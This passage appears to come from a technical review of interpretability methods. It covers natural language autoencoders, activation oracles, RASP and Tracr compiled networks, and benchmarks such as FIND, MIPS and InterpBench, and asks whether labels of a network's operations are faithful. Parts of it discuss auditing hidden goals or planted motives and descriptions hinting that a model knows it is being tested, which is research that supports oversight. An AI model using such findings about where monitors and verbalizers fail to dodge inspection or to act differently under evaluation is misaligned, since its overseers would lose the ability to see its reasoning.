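The same applies to "the model is adding 36 and 59, and is carrying the one". The numbers identify the state. If the words about carrying affect the reconstruction, the verbalizer gets credit when they move the rebuilt vector closer to the original, whether or not the model carries. The reconstructor starts as part of a language model reading text, so "carrying" may well produce something like the activation of a model reading about carrying, which needn't resemble the activation of a model that carries.

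Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that reconstruction favours true claims. They deleted single claims from descriptions, and deleting true ones hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims on a related subject also hurt more than deleting false claims on an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that the score therefore depends on how close a claim is to the activation, and that true claims do well because they tend to be closest. Both trends were noisy. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test whether training favours true claims about processing.

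Researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 some real NLA descriptions as examples, gave it only the text of a new competition problem, and had it make up a description for that problem. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten could match it. Sonnet never saw an activation, so a reconstruction score at that level can't show that a description contains anything about the target's reasoning.

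Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well the reconstructor separates true descriptions from false ones. He used an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and gave each candidate description c the score

score = cosine similarity between the activation rebuilt from c and the real activation

The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another model then changed a single claim in the description, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with the 50% expected from guessing, given a standard error of 6.7 points. A paraphrase that kept the meaning barely changed the score.

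This test may underrate the NLA. Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original description is true, and counts the altered version as false when the new content doesn't appear in the conversation. But Lek and colleagues found that 93% of claims lacked support for the NLA that Anthropic released for the same model. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which can't be ranked by truth. The test still shows that an NLA can reliably match a description to the right conversation while giving little help with the details. It covers only claims about the conversation, which are easier to check than claims about a procedure.

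### The guesses that training starts from

To find out how much the guesses in an NLA's warm start matter, researchers trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only those guesses.

For one NLA, the researchers ended every guess with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but the sentence was completely gone about an eighth of the way through reinforcement learning. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation.

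For another, Claude wrote guesses that were related to the text but false. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the claims in 1,000 descriptions from each trained NLA against the source text.

| Starting guesses | FVE after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, but one made about ten times as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning made the ordinary NLA's claims less plausible and hardly improved the other NLA's.

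This is probably partly because Claude usually quoted the end of the text correctly even in its false guesses. The final paragraph of an NLA description concerns the last token and contributes most to reconstruction. An NLA trained on only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in regular ways that the reconstructor could learn.

Unlike the sentence about Carthage, a label such as "carries the one" could help the reconstructor recognise sums, if the starting guesses mention carrying whenever the text contains a sum. Training could then preserve the label even if the target never carries. The experiments didn't test this, and they used one small model and less data than Anthropic did. The NLA for Opus 4.6 produces many more plausible claims, although its FVE is lower, at 0.61.

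### Changing the reward

Some of the confabulation may come from how NLAs score reconstructions. An ordinary reconstructor produces a single activation as its best guess, and Lek and colleagues show that this can fail to reward useful information.

Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of these directions. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions together. The smallest expected error for a single guess of length 1 is

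2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. The error is 2 with or without the word "horizontal", so the verbalizer earns nothing by writing it.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation h:

noisy copy = a × h + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1

The reconstructor uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between "right" and "up", the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose "right". The verbalizer receives a higher reward when its description makes the noise easier to remove across many noise levels. In effect, the reward depends on the whole range of activations that fit the description, not only on their average.

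| Model | Unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, ordinary NLA | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The classification columns show how well a model that saw only the description could answer questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense. Flow-NLA kept the descriptions about as useful and made them less inaccurate, but most of their claims were still unsupported. The new reward doesn't measure whether claims match the text either, and Lek and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee a faithful account of the mechanism.

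### How sure is the oracle?

False descriptions would do less harm if verbalizers marked them as uncertain. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares ways of estimating an oracle's confidence. A confidence score is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

One study tested four oracles, with between 8 and 27 billion parameters, on Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word test. The oracles named the right word in 17% to 65% of cases. Their ratings of their own confidence, from 0 to 100, were not a useful guide to whether they were right. In one pair of samples, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one.

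Asking the same question 20 times with some randomness worked much better. The confidence score is then

confidence = number of times the most common answer appears ÷ 20

For the same pair of samples, this gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. If the auditor could list the 20 possible secret words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked even better. This raised accuracy for every oracle and more than doubled it in the best case.

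An oracle could similarly score "carries", "looks up the last digit" and "adds angles" for a given activation. But the scores always add up to 100%, so one label could score far above the others even if the model used a method that wasn't on the list. Repeated sampling has a similar problem, because 20 answers can all name the school method simply because it is familiar. The secret words don't have this problem, since ordinary text doesn't make any one of them the expected answer. Torrielli and colleagues needed only five labelled secret words to tune the repeated sampling, but tuning it for operations would require correctly labelled operations.

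### From topics and goals to operations

Verbalizers have recovered information that a model didn't reveal, including secret words and a planted motive. In such work, their descriptions can be useful even if they are often wrong, because an auditor who gets one good lead among several bad ones can check them against the model's behaviour or training data, as Anthropic's engineers did with the unexpected replies in Russian.

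The experiments with edited descriptions, on the planned rhyme and the rewarded even numbers, also provide causal evidence. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited states influence the output but interpret the even-number result more modestly. The steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if it were told in a prompt that even numbers lose points. Such a response wouldn't show that the original state was a belief about rewards. Given the results on the competition problems, a further check would be to steer with edits taken from unrelated descriptions, a stricter control than the random direction in the original experiment.

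Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about descriptions that suggest a model knows it is being tested. These descriptions became more or less common when researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model, so some state must track the difference between tests and real use. But that state could represent artificial wording rather than a belief about being tested. A label for addition would be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose an NLA mentioned carrying for 36 + 59 but not for 32 + 51. Some state would have to differ between the two sums, but it might not represent carrying. Claude 3.5 Haiku's lookup feature for 6 and 9 is active for only the first sum, and Haiku doesn't carry.

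The broader disagreement is about how to confirm a description. Anthropic advises reading NLA descriptions for recurring themes, treating them as hypotheses and verifying them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that other means are often unavailable where the tool matters most, because a deployed model has no planted motive to compare the description with. This is a serious problem for hidden goals but less so for arithmetic, where researchers can choose the inputs, know every intermediate value and sometimes trace the circuit.

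Arithmetic is also harder to identify from a single activation than a topic or a goal. These can remain in the activations over many tokens, so a verbalizer that reads one activation has a fair chance of finding them. An operation is a change from one state to another, so the activation before a division might contain 14 and 7, and a later one might contain 2, but neither has to contain a representation of division. A verbalizer that reads only one of them would then have to infer the operation.

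Verbalizers may therefore be more reliable for intermediate values than for methods. When Gemma was asked how many diagonals an octagon has, the NLA's description gave the formula n(n − 3)/2 and the correct answer, 20, but neither of the intermediate values, 5 (8 − 3) and 40 (8 × 5). The formula appeared in descriptions from layer 38 onwards and the answer from layer 39, as expected if Gemma had used the formula. Gemma can also evaluate the formula when a prompt supplies it with n = 8. But octagons, the formula and the number 20 often occur together in textbooks, so Gemma could have recalled both the formula and the answer without using one to find the other. A 5 or a 40 in the description would have been better evidence that Gemma used the formula, especially if changing that value in the activation also changed the answer.

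## Testing labels against known algorithms

Nobody can check the NLA's description of how Gemma solved the octagon problem, because nobody knows how Gemma got the answer 20. To score a labelling method, researchers need networks whose procedure they already know. They can write the procedure into the weights, train a network to follow it, or work out by hand what a small trained network does.

### A program compiled into weights

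*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces a programming language called RASP, in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Two others, "select" and "aggregate", together act like an attention head. "Select" marks which positions each position reads from, and "aggregate" averages the values there. RASP has no loops that run for as long as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

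Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. One of their programs reads a string of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. The second makes each position read from itself and all earlier positions, and the third averages the marks. In the compiled network, an MLP carries out the first line and one attention head carries out the other two. The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer.

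The table shows what the network computes for "xacx", followed by two quantities that it doesn't compute.

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Number of x's so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| How recent the last x is | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

"Gives the fraction of letters so far that are x" is a correct label for the function. Someone who had seen only the first three outputs, 1, 1/2 and 1/3, might instead choose "tracks how recently x appeared", because dividing 1 by the number of letters since the last x, counting that x, gives the same values. The fourth output refutes that label.

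The label "counts the x's, then divides by the number of letters" is wrong but harder to reject, because it predicts every output correctly and describes how most people would work out the fraction. The network never holds the count. At the last position, the attention head gives each of the four marks a weight of 1/4 and adds the weighted marks, which turns 1, 0, 0, 1 directly into 1/2. A flexible probe could still find a count of 2, because the activation contains both the fraction and the position, and the probe could multiply 1/2 by 4.

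You could also write a RASP program for which the second label is true, because RASP has an operation that counts the positions a selector has marked. The resulting network would produce the same outputs as the original, but changing its stored 2 to a 3 would change the last output from 1/2 to 3/4. The original network has no such number to change. A labeller (any person, model or method that produces labels) that describes both networks as counting and dividing identifies the function correctly but is probably guessing the procedure.

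### From compiled networks to trained ones

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable throughout the network, and most of the weights are zero. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that compiled transformers often have more layers than they need and much larger embeddings than real transformers. A labelling method could do well on a compiled network by relying on this separation of variables, then fail on a trained network that stores many features in overlapping directions.

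Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A sorting program also stayed nearly perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched those of the original. The compressed network seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the compiler had given every possible position its own dimension. Compression made the network somewhat more realistic, but the researchers could no longer be sure what it was doing. They recommend treating a test on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

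A transformer that learns a task from examples may not learn the RASP program for it. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained transformers with those of the corresponding RASP programs and found varying degrees of similarity, with only a partial match for reversing a string. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a transformer won't necessarily learn a task easily just because a short RASP program exists for it.

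For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 networks to follow circuits chosen in advance, all but one of which came from Tracr. They assigned each step of a circuit to a component of the network, such as an attention head. During training they made interchange interventions on these components and penalised the network whenever its output differed from the circuit's.

Even when the assigned components behave perfectly under every swap, that penalty can leave other components influencing the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped activations in the unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out data. The weights of these networks look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's do.

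Sutter and colleagues objected that a flexible recoding can match any algorithm to any network. That objection has less force here because Gupta and colleagues decided which component would hold which variable before training. But the training determines only where each variable is held, not how an MLP computes it, so there would still be no known answer for checking a label of what happens inside one MLP. Gupta and colleagues built the benchmark to test methods that find circuits, and say that it isn't suitable for judging descriptions in ordinary language.

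Small networks that researchers have analysed by hand are the most realistic test cases, because they learned their own procedures. But the analysis used to check the labels may be wrong. If Zhong and colleagues had tried only the Clock formula on their Pizza network, they might have mistaken it for a Clock network and marked the correct label, "Pizza", as a mistake.

### Scoring labellers on known functions

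*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested language models as labellers on more than 2,000 functions. These include formulas, string operations such as reversing a word, detectors for a concept such as road transport, and factual relations such as country to capital. Some contain a hidden exception, such as returning "undefined" for every country in South America. The labeller sees only a function's inputs and outputs. In the main setting, it chooses the inputs itself, then writes a description, a program or both.

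The researchers scored programs by running them. To score a description, they had another language model read it and choose which of three input-output pairs came from the function, so a useless description would get about 33%. These are the results for GPT-4, the best labeller they tried:

| Functions | Scored on | Chose its own inputs | Received fixed examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Program | 33% | | |
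| Strings | Program | 23% | | |
| Strings | Description | 82% | | |
| Concepts | Description | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Facts | Description | 78% | 74% | 92% |

Overall, GPT-4 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately when it chose its own inputs. It is now an old model, and newer ones would probably do much better, but the gap between 82% and 23% on strings still matters because a vague description can be enough to pick one pair out of three, while a program has to produce the exact output. GPT-4 may also have understood some functions but written faulty code for them, which would explain part of the gap.

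One of the formulas drops from 9.7 to 0.7 as x passes 5.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5 and 3.81 at 6, but then wrote that the drop happens between −6 and 0. A reader might miss this error, but a single run of the program GPT-4 wrote to accompany its description can expose it. At x = 3, the program returns 0.7, while the function returns about 9.7.

The choice of test still matters, though. FIND counts a program as correct if

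average of (function − program)² ÷ average of function² < 0.1

for x between −128 and 128. GPT-4's program is badly wrong only between about −6 and 6, so its error works out at roughly 0.04, and this rule would pass it.

FIND also scores a label only on whether it describes what the function does. The benchmark includes small neural networks trained to imitate some of the formulas, and "takes the absolute value" is a correct answer for one of these regardless of how the network computes it. "Counts the x's, then divides" would get full marks for both of the RASP programs above.

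### Labels that run

A program is a stricter label than a sentence because it specifies an output for every input and needs no interpretation. It also has intermediate variables. If the label is meant to describe the procedure, each variable implies a prediction about what should happen when a researcher changes the corresponding part of the network.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, developed a method called MIPS that extracts such programs automatically. It works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden state, rather than on transformers. The steps are:

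1. Search for the smallest network that does the task with 100% accuracy on test examples.
2. Simplify its weights without changing what it outputs.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and try to read each cluster as a set of bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that update these values and produce the output, then write them as Python code.

For a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. The main lines of the extracted program are

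```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here c and d are the two bits to add, b is the carry from the previous column, and a is the output bit. The symbol ^ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. "Carries the one" is therefore a good label for this network, even in the sense taught at school. A researcher could test the label further by having the network add 1 and 1, which is 10 in binary, and switching off the carry between the two columns. If the network follows the program, the answer should change to 00.

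MIPS found a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, found one for 30, so it is often possible to find a correct program without examining the network. Both methods solved 19 of the tasks, and only MIPS solved another 13. Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program did it perfectly. They proved formally that their binary adder works for numbers of any length, but the proof covers only the program, not the network it came from. MIPS failed on all five tasks that involved adding in bases 3 to 7, so its success with carrying was limited to base 2.

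Even a program extracted from the hidden states isn't always unique. For the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS produced a program that stores five numbers and adds them. Without some of the simplifying steps, it produced one that starts from the values 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and updates them with lines such as

```
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
```

The second program also outputs the sum of the last five numbers. The two programs may well be the same procedure in different coordinates, but few people would label the second one "stores five numbers and adds them".

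Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) later extended program extraction to transformers in *Weights to Code*. They designed a transformer that is easy to translate into a program. Its residual stream is a list of separate numbers, its attention heads can only copy a number from one place to another, and its MLPs are split into tiny units that usually take two inputs each. They report results comparable to MIPS on the tasks both methods can handle, and their method also covers some tasks with continuous quantities. They could steer the network towards different programs for the same task by changing its architecture, but people labelling an existing language model can't choose its architecture.

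In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first rewrite entire small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, as programs in a variant of RASP. Each program computes the same function as its network if one approximation about rescaling holds exactly, but the program's size grows exponentially with the network's. They then delete every part whose removal barely changes the output and try to replace learned operations with simple ones from a library. They count the resulting program as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, its predictions match the network's at every position that matters.

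The method often produced short, readable programs for networks that also work on inputs longer than those they were trained on. Some of these programs copy a string, find the most common symbol or count brackets. The method failed on networks that don't generalise to longer inputs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest that those networks use more tangled mechanisms that don't resemble programs. That is plausible, but the rescaling approximation also tends to hold for the networks that generalise, so some of the failures could come from the method.

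These programs are better evidence about how a network works through a task than MIPS's match with the task, because the researchers built them from the network's own parts and deleted parts according to their causal effect. But a program that disagrees with its network on up to 10% of inputs could lack a step that matters only in rare cases.

### Language models that read weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small network directly and identify what a network was for from its weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) spent three days checking these claims and published preliminary results in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*.

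The researchers had Astra write a network that plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle returns a bouncing ball. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then each translated the network's weights back into Python. The researchers let the two models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The models could also translate networks that played badly, reproducing their mistakes, so they can't simply have written a sensible Breakout program. They succeeded even when told nothing about the game.

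This is an impressive result for executable labels, but the Breakout network that the MIT researchers described resembles Tracr's networks more than a trained one. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero, and its units work like on-off switches.

Networks that had learned to play games by trial and error were harder to describe. Goworek and colleagues showed Astra and Opus 5.5 the weights of four such networks, three times each. Both models named the game correctly every time, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. However, a simple heatmap of the first layer also shows where each kind of object appears on the board, which is often enough to identify a familiar game. The researchers therefore trained networks on three games that weren't in the original study. Astra reliably worked out the layout but mostly missed the rules. For example, it identified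 Whac-A-Mole but incorrectly described the player as hitting a mole by stepping on it. The player has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action.

In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship and has to dodge its bullets. Astra called it Frogger or something similar in all three attempts. It described the movement nearly correctly but never identified the spaceship as the source of the bullets. This is much like calling an unfamiliar method of addition "carrying the one", although the game's layout may resemble Frogger's.

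Shuffling a network's weights is a good way to expose labels that don't depend on the network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, answered "Pac-Man" in seven of eight tests on shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

### When the operation is rare

A labeller can do well on a test and still be wrong most of the times it names an operation in ordinary text, because most positions there don't involve that operation. Suppose an operation occurs at 5% of positions, and the labeller names it at 90% of those positions and at 10% of the others. About 68% of its labels will then be wrong.

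Out of 1,000 positions, 50 involve the operation and the labeller finds 45 of them. It also names the operation at 95 of the other 950. The share of its labels that are right is therefore

45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

In general, if p is how common the operation is, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share is

pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

If the operation occurred in half of the test cases, the same labeller would be right 90% of the times it applied the label. To reach 90% when the operation occurs at 5% of positions, it would have to reduce its false alarms from 10% to about 0.5%. A test in which the operation is always present can't measure false alarms.

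Checking each label a second time would help if the two checks made independent mistakes. With the same error rates, an average of 40.5 correct labels and 9.5 false ones would pass both checks, so 81% of the labels that passed would be right. Intervening on the network is a better second check than asking a verbalizer again, because its errors have different causes from the verbalizer's.

### What a decisive test needs

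Researchers could test whether a verbalizer can distinguish carrying from the method Claude 3.5 Haiku used, which combines an estimate with a memorised last digit. They could train some copies of a language model to carry and others to use Haiku's method, as Gupta and colleagues did with simpler circuits, until all the copies gave the same answers over a stated range of sums.

Because both methods give the same answers to the same prompts, a text-only model can only guess which copy it is dealing with and should score 50%. A verbalizer that reliably does better must be using information from the activations. Some prompts should require addition without using "plus", "sum" or a plus sign, as the journal citation does.

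If the verbalizer's training included labelled examples from these copies, it might have learned to recognise each copy by some quirk and memorised its label. The researchers can check for this by training a second verbalizer on randomly assigned labels, as a scrambled-label control, and by running the main test on copies left out of the original verbalizer's training.

Researchers can then test each label with an intervention. If the verbalizer labels a copy's method as carrying, switching on the copy's carry during 32 + 51 should change the answer from 83 to 93. The verbalizer must also have a "none of these" option, and some copies should add by a method that isn't on its list, such as combining angles. Most positions should involve no addition, so that false alarms affect the results as much as they would in use.

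Several studies have met one or more of these conditions:

| Condition | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outputs, different procedures | Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks | They compared formulas and didn't test a labeller |
| No operator words | Lindsey and colleagues' journal citation | People named the features |
| Text-only baseline | Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues' copy of the model without activations | The questions were about facts |
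| Scrambled labels | Eftekharizadeh's shuffled options | The labels were answer options, not operations |
| Intervention that follows from the label | Lindsey and colleagues' swap of 6 + 9 for 9 + 9 | It tests one step of the addition |
| "None of these" | Huang, Bakalova and colleagues' 90% threshold, which lets the method reject a program | It covers small networks on formal tasks |

None of these studies meets all six conditions. Lindsey and colleagues come close in some respects. They predicted how an intervention would affect a prompt that never mentions addition, but they had no second model that reached the same answers by a different method.

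Planting the procedures is probably the hardest part. Gupta and colleagues' networks usually took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics card, but the one for completing sentences with names has only six layers. A verbalizer typically starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the model being described must be able to write. Researchers would therefore have to plant a method of addition in a full language model without damaging its other abilities, and make sure the model stops using its old method.
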